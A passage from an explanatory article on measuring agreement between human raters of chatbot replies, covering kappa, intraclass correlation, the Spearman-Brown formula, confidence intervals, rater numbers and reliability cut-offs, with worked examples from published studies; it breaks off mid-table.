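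Both shortcuts can make agreement look better than it is. Software tends to find the obvious cases, on which people agree easily. Even if the unsafe replies are typical, kappa from a balanced sample doesn't describe agreement in ordinary use. The two equally skilled raters in the earlier table would have a kappa of 0.72 on the balanced sample and 0.30 on ordinary replies. A team should state how it chose the items, and have two people rate a random sample if it plans to publish the rate of unsafe replies. For graded scores, it can include some replies it knows are mediocre or bad, but it should report agreement on the good ones separately if it wants to compare those.

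Whatever the sample, a paper should report how often each rater used each category and how well the raters agreed on each category. With two raters and two categories, printing the four counts is simpler.

Researchers should choose the coefficient before they see the ratings, as with the weights in weighted kappa. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* cites a comparison in which 20 agreement measures gave significantly different results on the same data, and the coefficients for A and B's safety ratings range from −0.03 to 0.94. Switching to AC1 because kappa was low would hide the most important fact about these ratings, which is that the two raters never agreed on an unsafe reply.

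## How many raters are enough?

With more raters, an estimate of agreement is more precise because it depends less on who happened to take part, but the agreement itself is no higher on average. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha compare pairs of ratings. If three more people like A and B scored the 100 replies in the running example, there would be ten pairs of raters instead of one, but the unweighted coefficient would on average still be about 0.52. The average score for each reply would also be more reliable, since one person's harsh or careless score counts for less among five scores than among two.

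*Better Together* examines how consistently people apply the US standards for intelligence reports. It reports the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average score of groups of 2 to 15 raters. The ICC was 0.498 with two raters (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.80) and 0.897 with 15 (0.85 to 0.94). Yet these figures imply that one rater's score had a reliability of about 0.33 in the groups of two and 0.37 in the groups of 15, so individual raters were about as reliable in large groups as in small ones.

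### Types of intraclass correlation

To work out how much of the variance comes from real differences between items, researchers treat each score as a sum of parts, as *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out:

score = overall average + quality of the item + leniency of the rater + everything else

If V stands for the variance of each part, the reliability of one rater's score is

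absolute agreement = V(items) ÷ [V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

consistency = V(items) ÷ [V(items) + V(rest)]

Absolute agreement counts differences in leniency between raters as error, while consistency ignores them. For the reliability of an average of k ratings, every variance except V(items) is divided by k.

Both formulas come from a two-way model, which requires the same raters to score every item. If each item has its own raters, researchers have to use a one-way model, which can't separate rater leniency from other sources of error. *Validation of virtual reality orbitometry bridges digital and physical worlds* points out that consistency can't be calculated from a one-way model.

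The two raters from the first section, who gave four replies scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 1, 2, 3 and 4, show how much the type matters:

| | One rater's score | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Two-way, consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Consistency is enough for comparing replies or chatbots that every rater has scored. Absolute agreement is needed if replies have to reach a pass mark or the raters will later divide the work. If the raters rotate, the study needs the one-way version or a statistical model with a term for each rater.

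Papers usually give the type as a label such as ICC(2,1). In the notation Shrout and Fleiss introduced in 1979, the first number identifies the model and the second is the number of ratings averaged. For the model, 1 means one-way, 2 means two-way with absolute agreement, and 3 means two-way with consistency. A 2 also implies that the raters are a random sample of possible raters, and a 3 that only these raters' ratings are of interest. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms that McGraw and Wong defined in 1996, four of which have no label in the older notation, so describing the choice in words is safer.

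### The Spearman-Brown formula

Suppose V(items) is 0.4 and all the other variance adds up to 0.6. The reliability of one rater's score is then 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.40. If the errors are independent, averaging three ratings cuts the error variance from 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves V(items) unchanged. The reliability of the average is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67.

In general, if T is the variance between items and E is the error variance of one rating,

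mean-rating reliability = T ÷ (T + E/k) = kT ÷ (kT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E turns T into the single-rater reliability, r, and E into 1 − r:

mean-rating reliability = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Psychologists mostly use it to predict how reliable a test would be if they made it longer. With a single-rater reliability of 0.40, it gives 0.67 for three raters, 0.77 for five and 0.80 for six. Each added rater improves reliability by less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 would take 14 raters.

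A team can also use the formula to plan a study. If two or three people rate a small pilot sample, the number of raters needed is

k = [target × (1 − r)] ÷ [r × (1 − target)]

| Single-rater reliability | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 3 |

The prediction assumes that the new raters resemble the old ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of a child's aggressiveness, rated either by two trained students or by the child's parents. Researchers can train more students, but they can't add more parents, so predicting the reliability of six parents is pointless. The same problem arises when people rate their own conversations with a chatbot, since nobody else took part in them.

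The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters prefer longer replies, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the preference, and it counts as a real difference between replies in the ICC.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, report both kinds of reliability. They put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and five clinicians scored all 252 replies. The clinicians had trained together and practiced on 30 other replies. The researchers used the two-way ICC for absolute agreement:

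| | One clinician | Average of five | Spearman-Brown prediction for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.647 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Empathy | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Overall quality | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

The match is perfect because both columns of ICCs come from the same variances, so the higher figure adds no evidence of agreement beyond the lower one. The formula also shows that the study had more clinicians than it needed to meet its own standard. Yu and colleagues considered 0.75 acceptable, and the average of two clinicians would have reached 0.79 for accuracy, while the average of three would have reached 0.79 for empathy.

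### One rater or the average?

In *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), Wong and Paritosh complain that many researchers use average ratings but report the reliability of individual ones, which makes their data look less reliable than they are. *ESC-Skills* does this by reporting a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for individual scores, although its results are averages of three people's scores.

Wong and Paritosh define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two repetitions of a study that combines k ratings per item. Researchers can use any suitable coefficient and any way of combining ratings. For example, if a majority vote decides whether each reply is safe, they could have two panels of five people vote on every reply and calculate kappa between the two panels' majority votes. The Spearman-Brown formula wouldn't work here because it applies to averages.

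To test the idea, Wong and Paritosh used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. Researchers use only the average rating for each pair. The ICC is 0.590 for one person's ratings and 0.950 for the average of 13. Wong and Paritosh then repeated the study twice with online workers, collecting 13 new ratings per pair each time. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from the two repetitions and 0.940 between the averages. The Spearman-Brown formula predicted reliability well across the range from 1 to 13 raters, even when they used only two ratings per pair to make the prediction.

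Repeating a study is expensive, so they also drew repeated random samples from the existing ratings. For the original data this gave 0.953, close to the 0.950 from the ICC. They recommend resampling mainly when each item has many ratings, so it doesn't suit most studies with three raters.

Wong and Paritosh advise researchers to report both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the k-rater figure describes the data that people will use. Reporting only the k-rater figure is most misleading when the study doesn't use averaged scores. Suppose three people all rate 50 replies and then divide up another 1,000. If the single-rater reliability is 0.40, the average of their scores on the shared replies has a reliability of 0.67, but that figure doesn't apply to the other 1,000 scores, which each come from one person.

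The average of many ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree very poorly. If a single rater's reliability is only 0.10, the average of 40 raters still has a reliability of 0.82. That may be good enough for ranking replies, but anyone who read only the 0.82 might conclude that the instructions were clear and that one or two raters would be enough next time.

In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (Ozcan and Allaf, 2026), three orthodontists scored 312 replies from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, in English and Turkish. For empathy, the ICC for the three raters' average score was 0.56, which the paper calls moderate, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30, far below the 0.667 the paper treats as acceptable. Ozcan and Allaf say that the two coefficients measure different things and that alpha tends to be conservative on short scales with little variance.

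The number of raters explains almost the whole gap. Alpha describes individual scores, and putting it into the Spearman-Brown formula gives nearly the same values as the reported ICCs:

| | Alpha | Prediction for the average of three | Reported ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Empathy | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Patient-centeredness | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Personalization | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

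Ozcan and Allaf are right that the ICC is more relevant to their results, which use the average of the three scores. But an ICC of 0.56 means that 44% of the variance in the average empathy scores doesn't come from differences between replies. Raising the ICC to 0.80 would take about ten orthodontists.

Alpha was only 0.01 for accuracy and safety. Even with 100 raters, the reliability of their average score would be 0.50. About nine-tenths of the scores were a 4 or a 5, so hiring more orthodontists would have wasted money. The study needed replies that differed more in accuracy and safety.

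The researchers call their ICC absolute agreement, but in practice it measures consistency, because they first adjusted each person's scores to remove nearly all differences in leniency. They did this because the three orthodontists' average scores in a pilot were 3.31, 3.79 and 4.17. In the main study, the adjustment raised the mean ICC over the six criteria from 0.23 to 0.38. Consistency is a suitable measure for comparing chatbots here, because all three people scored every reply. A clinic that used one orthodontist's unadjusted scores to approve replies should expect much lower reliability.

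### More replies or more raters?

Some studies would gain more from extra questions than from extra raters. In the diabetic-kidney study, the five clinicians agreed closely on which replies were safe, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854. By majority vote, ChatGPT gave 39 safe replies out of 42 and Doubao, the lowest-scoring chatbot, gave 35, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A sixth clinician would hardly have changed this result, and more questions would have been a much better way to find out whether the two chatbots differed in safety.

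Suppose a team can afford 600 ratings of one chatbot, and the variances are 0.4 between replies and 0.6 for error, as before. The team can spread the ratings over N replies with K raters each. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the chatbot's average score, is the square root of (0.4 + 0.6/K) ÷ N:

| Raters per reply (K) | Replies (N) | Reliability of a reply's average | Standard error of the chatbot's average |
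|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.40 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.071 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.145 |

If the total number of ratings is fixed, using more raters per reply makes each reply's score more reliable but the chatbot's average less precise. Rating the same reply again reduces only the rating error, while rating a new reply also reduces the chance that the team picked unusually good or bad replies. A team that only wants the chatbot's average should therefore rate most replies once and have several people rate a smaller shared set to measure agreement. If it wants to know which individual replies are good, it needs several raters for each.

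(The table assumes that errors are independent from one rating to the next. If the same few people rate everything, their shared leniency doesn't average out over more replies.)

Several recent simulations suggest using many more raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, find that even five to ten are often too few. They simulate two AI systems that rate items themselves, and ask how many human ratings it takes to show which system's ratings are closer to people's. Their results apply directly to software that flags unsafe replies, but only indirectly to a comparison of two chatbots' average scores. Homan and colleagues say their method could be adapted to such comparisons, but they don't test this.

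They fitted the simulation to seven datasets, mostly social media posts that people had rated for toxicity or hate speech. One system's ratings followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's deviated slightly from it. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings at which the difference was statistically significant, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

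The researchers scored each system by its average distance from the mean human rating on a dataset of toxic comments. To tell two systems apart, they needed 500 ratings when the worse system's errors were fairly large, 2,000 when those errors were halved, and 10,000 when they were halved again. With 2,000 ratings, the best design had 100 people rate each of 20 comments. With 1,000 items, the researchers recommend at least 25 raters per item.

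A simplified example shows why so many raters help. Suppose people's ratings of a comment, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically differ from their average by 0.2. One system's ratings have the same average and spread, and a second system's have the same spread but average 0.05 higher. If we compare single ratings, the two systems differ from the human rating by 0.226 and 0.229 on average, which is almost the same. If we compare averages of 100 ratings, they differ from the human average by 0.023 and 0.051, and the gap between the systems is eight times as large. The same total number of ratings covers only a hundredth as many comments, but each comparison is much less noisy, so the chance error in the overall result is only about 1.5 times as large.

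### Why the best number depends on the measure

The results differ for categories such as safe and unsafe. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations for five sets of categorical ratings in *Forest vs Tree*. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000, with up to 500 raters per item. One simulated system matched the distribution of human answers, and the other replaced part of that distribution with noise.

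One of the five datasets consists of chatbot conversations. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations for safety, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The conversations had at most five turns, and the people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke unsafe replies. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

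*Forest vs Tree* compares several measures of how well a system matches people. Accuracy takes the most common human answer to each item and checks whether it is also the system's most common answer. Total variation compares the full shares, so it distinguishes an item that 55% of people call unsafe from one that 95% do. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget when noise made up 30% of the worse system's answers, and the best number of raters at that budget:

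| | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (2 categories) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES conversations (3) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments (2) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job-related tweets, point of view (5) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job-related tweets, job changes (12) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

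A majority vote works best for telling a good system from a worse one when there is only one voter. Suppose 80% of people call a reply safe. The good system also answers "safe" 80% of the time, and the worse system, which answers at random in 30% of cases, does so 71% of the time. With one answer per system, the good system matches a randomly chosen person 68.0% of the time and the worse one 62.6%. With majorities of 25 answers, both systems' majorities are nearly always "safe", and they match the majority of 25 people 99.9% and 98.7% of the time. Voting removes most of the worse system's mistakes along with the human disagreement, and the same budget covers only a twenty-fifth as many replies.

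When there are many categories, two individual answers rarely match even if both are reasonable, so voting becomes more useful. In simulations with one category more common than the rest, the best number of raters for accuracy rose from 1 with two categories to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Total variation needs many raters regardless of the number of categories, because with one rater the estimated share of "unsafe" answers can only be 0% or 100%.

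Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to reviewing a restaurant by having 1,000 people try one meal each or 20 people try the same 50 meals. They recommend more items for matching a majority vote and more raters per item, often more than ten, for capturing the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters.

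The general advice is sensible, but the exact numbers are a poor guide for a real study. A budget of 500 ratings with 80 per conversation covers only six conversations, and 250 ratings with 240 per tweet cover only one tweet. This can work in a simulation where the worse system has the same kind of flaw everywhere, but a real chatbot might handle six conversations well and fail on medical questions that none of them included. The budget of 1,000 also assumes a system with a lot of noise, and smaller differences require far more ratings. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the recommendations by collecting new data.

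These simulations also wrongly treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, correct this by tracking who gave which rating. For DICES, they drew random conversations and random raters, and kept each rater's answers to all the chosen conversations together. They compared this with drawing raters separately for each conversation, which hides how one strict rater can affect every result. For the toxic comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, they kept each batch together.

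Ignoring raters' identities made the results look more certain than they were. For the toxic comments, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for average error. For DICES, the number needed for average error stayed at 1,000, but the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. When the worse system had less noise, DICES accuracy required 25,000 ratings if the researchers ignored identities, and 50,000 weren't enough if they tracked them.

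The toxic comments had only five ratings each, so the simulation reached larger numbers of raters by drawing the same people repeatedly. Pandita and colleagues admit that this is an imperfect substitute for more raters. Still, the direction of the effect makes sense, because if a few people rate everything, adding items doesn't average out their habits.

### Raters per reply and the size of the pool

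The number of ratings per item doesn't show how many people took part in a study:

| | Items | Ratings per item | People in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic-kidney replies | 252 | 5 | 5 |
| Toxic comments | 107,620 | 5 | 17,280 |
| DICES, smaller set | 350 | 123 | 123 |
| DICES, larger set | 990 | 60–70 | 173 |

The diabetic-kidney study and the toxic comments both have five ratings per item, but they can be used to answer very different questions. Five clinicians may be enough to check medical facts, but they can't show how opinions vary among thousands of users.

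Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer its new version and 40% prefer the old one, and a team asks three randomly chosen users. The chance that at least two of them prefer the old version is 35%. If the three users rated 10,000 conversations instead of 100, the team would measure their preferences very precisely, but that chance would still be 35%. If the team asked 101 users instead, the chance that most of them prefer the old version would be about 2%.

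A team that can afford 3,000 ratings could have three people each rate the same 1,000 replies, or 300 people each rate ten. Both designs give every reply three ratings, but the second uses a hundred times as many raters. That makes individual leniency harder to correct and training more work, so the second design suits questions of taste better than questions that require expertise.

A large pool of raters also has to represent the chatbot's users. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity, but 49 of the 104 raters they kept belonged to Generation Z and only 13 were multiracial. All 104 lived in the United States. Their average opinion of a conversation may be very stable and still differ from that of the chatbot's users in India.

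The DICES raters disagreed a great deal, even with more than 100 ratings per conversation. Their majority also differed from the safety experts' label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Adding more members of the public would make the majority more stable, but it wouldn't settle whether the experts or the public should decide what counts as safe.

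## How uncertain is a coefficient, and how high should it be?

Another sample of replies would have given a different coefficient. A 95% confidence interval shows how different it might have been. If many teams repeated a study with new samples, about 95% of their intervals should contain the coefficient that the raters would get if they rated all the replies from which the samples came.

### A formula for large samples

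For Cohen's kappa and n items, a simple approximation is

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ n] ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The standard error for raters A and B is √(0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 100) ÷ 0.65, or 0.071. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of their coefficient of 0.52, from 0.38 to 0.66.

The formula treats chance agreement as fixed, although it would also change with other replies. Unofficial Google Data Science credits Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt with the full formula, which gives 0.070 for A and B. The shortcut is less accurate when one category dominates. For the safety ratings with one shared flag, where kappa was 0.22, it gives 0.31 and the full formula 0.21. (With so few flags, neither is trustworthy.)

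Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many items. With the same pattern of agreement as A and B's, the simple formula gives:

| Replies | Standard error | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.24 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.38 to 0.66 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.45 to 0.59 |

Rare categories need far more replies. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for text-analysis software, gives the rule of thumb that a sample should be large enough for raters to match by chance at least five times in each category. A and B's 100 replies are just enough for the score of 1. If each rater calls 3% of replies unsafe, the "unsafe" category would need about 5,600 replies.

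### The bootstrap

Krippendorff's alpha has no comparably simple formula, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for all the replies:

1. Draw as many items as the study had, at random, returning each one before the next draw. Some items will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each keeps all its ratings.
2. Recalculate the coefficient from the drawn items, including the expected disagreement.
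3. Repeat this several thousand times. Hayes and Krippendorff find little gain beyond 10,000.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

The five replies from the section on Fleiss' kappa had a kappa of 0.60. Kappa is 0.37 if the draw produces replies 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and 0.79 if it produces 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. There are only 3,125 possible draws, so we can calculate kappa for all of them instead of sampling. The interval runs from −0.07 to 1.00. The upper limit is 1 because about 8% of the draws leave out both replies on which the raters disagreed.

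With few items, even these wide intervals tend to be too narrow. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* simulated studies with 64 scores each, ranging from 16 items with four raters to four items with 16 raters. The bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, because a small resample full of duplicates varies less than the original data. The usual bootstrap for alpha did even worse when agreement was high, because it recalculates the observed disagreement but holds the expected disagreement fixed. The paper recommends the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and estimates the uncertainty from how much the coefficient changes.

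In Krippendorff's 12-item example, nominal alpha is 0.743 by the customary method, with an interval from 0.459 to 1.000. Removing the one item that received four different ratings raises alpha to 0.857 and the lower end of the interval to 0.679.

### What to draw: pairs, conversations, raters

For the 40 election articles, Hayes and Krippendorff report an ordinal alpha of 0.760, with an interval from 0.708 to 0.808. To compute the interval, their program draws from the 239 pairs of ratings instead of from the 40 articles. This is a mistake if the interval is meant to apply to other articles, because pairs from the same article are not independent. One ambiguous article with four raters can produce several mismatched pairs.

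Hayes and Krippendorff print the full data, so we can check how much this matters. The interval version of alpha is 0.757, and their method implies a standard error of about 0.025. Keeping each article's ratings together raises the standard error to 0.039, and letting the expected disagreement vary as well raises it to 0.049. The confidence interval is then roughly 0.66 to 0.85, about twice as wide as the published one. Hayes and Krippendorff put the risk that the true alpha is below 0.70 at 1.25%, but with the larger standard error it is around 12%.

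Chatbot studies have the same problem when they rate several turns from each conversation. A rater who misunderstands what the user wants may misjudge every later turn. Suppose A and B's 100 replies had come from ten conversations with ten replies each, and mismatches within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), from 0.071 to 0.119, and the interval would widen to 0.29 to 0.76. The bootstrap accounts for this if it draws whole conversations. If a study pools scores for empathy, helpfulness and safety into one coefficient, all the scores for a conversation likewise have to be drawn together, because treating them as independent could make the sample appear three times as large.

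Resampling only the items measures uncertainty about agreement between these particular raters, which is enough if the same two people will do all the rating. A claim about raters in general requires resampling the raters too, and excluding any comparison between a rater and their own duplicate. Two raters are far too few for this. With only two of the seven pathologists, the pathology study could have found a quadratic kappa anywhere from 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the pair.

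Even a bootstrap that resamples raters gives an interval only for the population they came from. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, had people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label emotions in the same videos of faces, collecting about four million judgments. For "contemplation", kappa was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur.

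### Two studies with few questions

Health researchers often test chatbots on only a few questions. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025) used nine questions about back pain that spreads into the leg. Two reviewers classified each chatbot's answers as "should do", "could do", "do not do" or "uncertain". Fleiss' kappa for ChatGPT-4o was 0.54 with a standard error of 0.23, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.99.

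The paper calls this agreement "moderate" and the kappa of 0.85 for ChatGPT-3.5 "almost perfect". But the two kappas differ by 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.27 if the estimates are independent. All six chatbots' kappas are compatible with a single value of about 0.76, so there is no good evidence that the reviewers found some chatbots harder to grade than others.

Rossettini and colleagues helpfully report standard errors, but one of them is misleading. For one reviewer's repeated grades of Copilot's answers, kappa is 1.0 with a standard error of 0. The usual formulas always give a standard error of 0 when agreement is perfect, and so does the bootstrap, because it has no mismatches to draw. But two people who match on nine questions out of nine could still disagree on more than a quarter of all questions.

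Kamal (2025), in *AI Chatbots in Pediatric Orthopedics*, put ten questions about bowlegs and ten about knock knees to three chatbots. The ICC for the surgeons' average score on the clarity of Copilot's replies about bowlegs was 0.641, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.903. Ten replies are too few to tell whether the surgeons' average is nearly worthless or very reliable. Kamal calculated a separate ICC for each condition, chatbot and criterion. Combining the two conditions would have doubled the replies behind each estimate.

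According to the paper, five surgeons scored every reply from 1 to 5. However, the median scores include 4.67, which is possible if each reply's score is the average of three whole numbers, but not five. The published intervals also match a calculation for three raters. The ICC of 0.641 implies a reliability for one surgeon of about 0.37 if there were three raters, or 0.26 if there were five.

### Better than chance is a low standard

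Kamal also reports a p-value of 0.031 for the same ICC, which is statistically significant even though the interval includes zero. Both can be true because the usual test for an ICC is one-sided and the interval is two-sided. The p-value means that an ICC this high would rarely occur if the surgeons' scores were unrelated.

Saying that kappa is significantly above zero is a very weak claim. If A and B had rated 1,000 replies and used each score at the same rates as before, a kappa of 0.05 would have been significantly above zero, even though they would have matched on only about 38% of the replies, compared with 35% by chance. James points out that a p-value doesn't show how large the agreement is or how precisely it has been estimated.

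Hayes and Krippendorff consider the test irrelevant. They say that the reliability of trustworthy data must not deviate significantly from perfect, and that researchers must ask whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable. The second requirement is right, but the first would favor small studies, since nine questions are rarely enough to show a significant deviation from any value. It is safer to choose a minimum in advance and require the lower end of the interval to exceed it. Hayes and Krippendorff's program supports a similar check by estimating the risk that the true alpha falls below a chosen minimum.

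### Where the cut-offs come from

The labels "moderate" and "almost perfect" come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists rated how certain it was that each patient had multiple sclerosis. Kappa was 0.21 for patients from Winnipeg and 0.30 for those from New Orleans. Landis and Koch described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that data become usable at any of them.

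A and B's agreement is moderate by unweighted kappa (0.52) but substantial with linear (0.62) or quadratic (0.72) weights. Sampling error matters as much as the choice of weights, since the interval for the unweighted kappa extends from fair to substantial. These labels are also not adjusted for prevalence. The two equally skilled raters in the section on rare categories had substantial agreement when half of the replies were unsafe but only fair agreement when 3% were.

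Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha are stricter. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and to require a higher alpha when lives are at stake. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the 0.80 to a remark he made in 1980 about content analysis, that correlations between two hand-labeled variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below that level.

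There is a real effect behind this remark, because random errors in ratings weaken correlations. If the true correlation between two variables is 0.50 and both have the same reliability, researchers will on average observe 0.50 times that reliability:

| Reliability of both variables | Observed correlation | Items needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | about 25 |
| 0.667 | 0.33 | about 36 |
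| 0.50 | 0.25 | about 62 |

A study needs more items as reliability falls, but nothing changes abruptly at 0.80. With 200 items, a study could easily find this correlation at a reliability of 0.50. The argument is also barely relevant to most chatbot evaluations, which compare averages. In the previous section, 600 replies with one rating each gave a precise average even though the single-rater reliability was only 0.40.

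For the ICC, many researchers use bands from Koo and Li (2016): poor below 0.50, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.90 and excellent above that. James presents such standards as a convention in medical and psychometric research, where people tend to demand higher values than they do for kappa. A team can move up a band by averaging more raters, so a label only makes sense for the number of raters whose scores the study will use. In the diabetic-kidney study, the reliability of the empathy scores was moderate for one clinician (0.552) and good for the average of five (0.860).

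Wong and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are unreasonable for subjective questions put to a diverse pool of raters. They also blame the thresholds for a decline in the reporting of agreement, because researchers who expect a coefficient below 0.6 may leave it out.

### What a wrong decision costs

What counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment, according to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. A team can apply this by using the table of ratings to count the decisions that would change.

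Suppose a team releases only the replies that score 3. In the running example, A would release 40 of the 100 replies, and B would reject six of those. Having B read the 40 as well would catch all six, or about one for every seven readings. If B's objections are usually right, the second reading is worthwhile whenever keeping back a bad reply is worth more than the effort of seven readings. It probably isn't worthwhile for a chatbot that suggests films and obviously is for one that advises on medication, even though kappa for the pass mark is 0.65 in both cases.

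B would also have released 11 replies that A rejected. If withholding a good reply is the worse mistake, B should instead read the 60 replies that A rejected.

### Random and systematic disagreement

Two sets of ratings can have the same kappa but distort a comparison of chatbots by very different amounts. Suppose chatbots X and Y each write 100 replies, and exactly half of each chatbot's replies deserve to pass. One rater judges all 200 correctly. The other makes 20 mistakes, either spread evenly over both chatbots and over good and bad replies, or all from passing bad replies by Y because they are long and sound confident.

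| | Mistakes spread evenly | All mistakes favor Y |
|---|---|---|
| X's pass rate, second rater | 50% | 50% |
| Y's pass rate, second rater | 50% | 70% |
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both columns reach Krippendorff's higher cut-off, but in the second, two equally good chatbots appear to be 20 percentage points apart, or 10 if the team averages the two raters. Rating more replies would reduce the effect of random mistakes but would only make the false difference look more certain.

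Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated a similar problem in machine learning. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human raters with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the raters' errors were random, the network performed well even at low kappas, and it matched the correct labels better than the corrupted ones. When the raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so its accuracy could look higher against the corrupted labels than it was against the correct ones. This happened at kappas between 0.67 and 0.80, and above 0.80 when the pattern the network had to learn was weak.

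The simulation concerns software that learns from labels, and Reidsma and Carletta expect other uses of data to have different problems. Their advice to study the pattern of disagreement still applies to chatbot evaluations. They suggest taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether the two sets of labels are related, since random disagreements should show no relation. The test needs an adjustment because removing the items with matching labels itself creates a relation. If one rater gave a disputed item a 1, the other cannot have done so. With two categories, the labels on disputed items are always opposite, so the test is useless for safe-or-unsafe ratings.

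A simpler check is to count who gave the higher score. A did so on 16 of the 31 disputed replies and B on 15, so neither is more lenient overall. But A gave the higher score in 10 of the 14 disputes between a 1 and a 2, and B in 10 of the 16 between a 2 and a 3. A may be using the middle score more freely, but there are too few disputes to be sure. When comparing chatbots, the team should repeat the count separately for each chatbot, and for long and short replies. This would reveal the problem in the second column of the table above, where all 20 disputes involve Y. The check can't detect a bias that both raters share.

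### Comparing with a replication

Wong and colleagues propose judging a coefficient by repeating the study. A second group of people rates the same items, and the researchers calculate agreement within each group and between the groups. They measure agreement between the groups with cross-kappa, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but pairs each rating from one group with a rating from the other. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog gives an example with four items and two raters in each group. The ratings disagree in 25% of the 16 pairs where both are for the same item, and in 43.75% of all 64 possible pairs, which include ratings of different items. Cross-kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.4375, or about 0.43.

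Low agreement within the groups also lowers cross-kappa, so Wong and colleagues add a normalized version:

normalized cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(kappa in group 1 × kappa in group 2)

It is roughly the correlation that the two groups' average ratings would have if there were no rating errors. Three emotions from their study show how the measures can differ:

| | Kappa in Mexico City | Kappa in the other city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
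|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness (with Budapest) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
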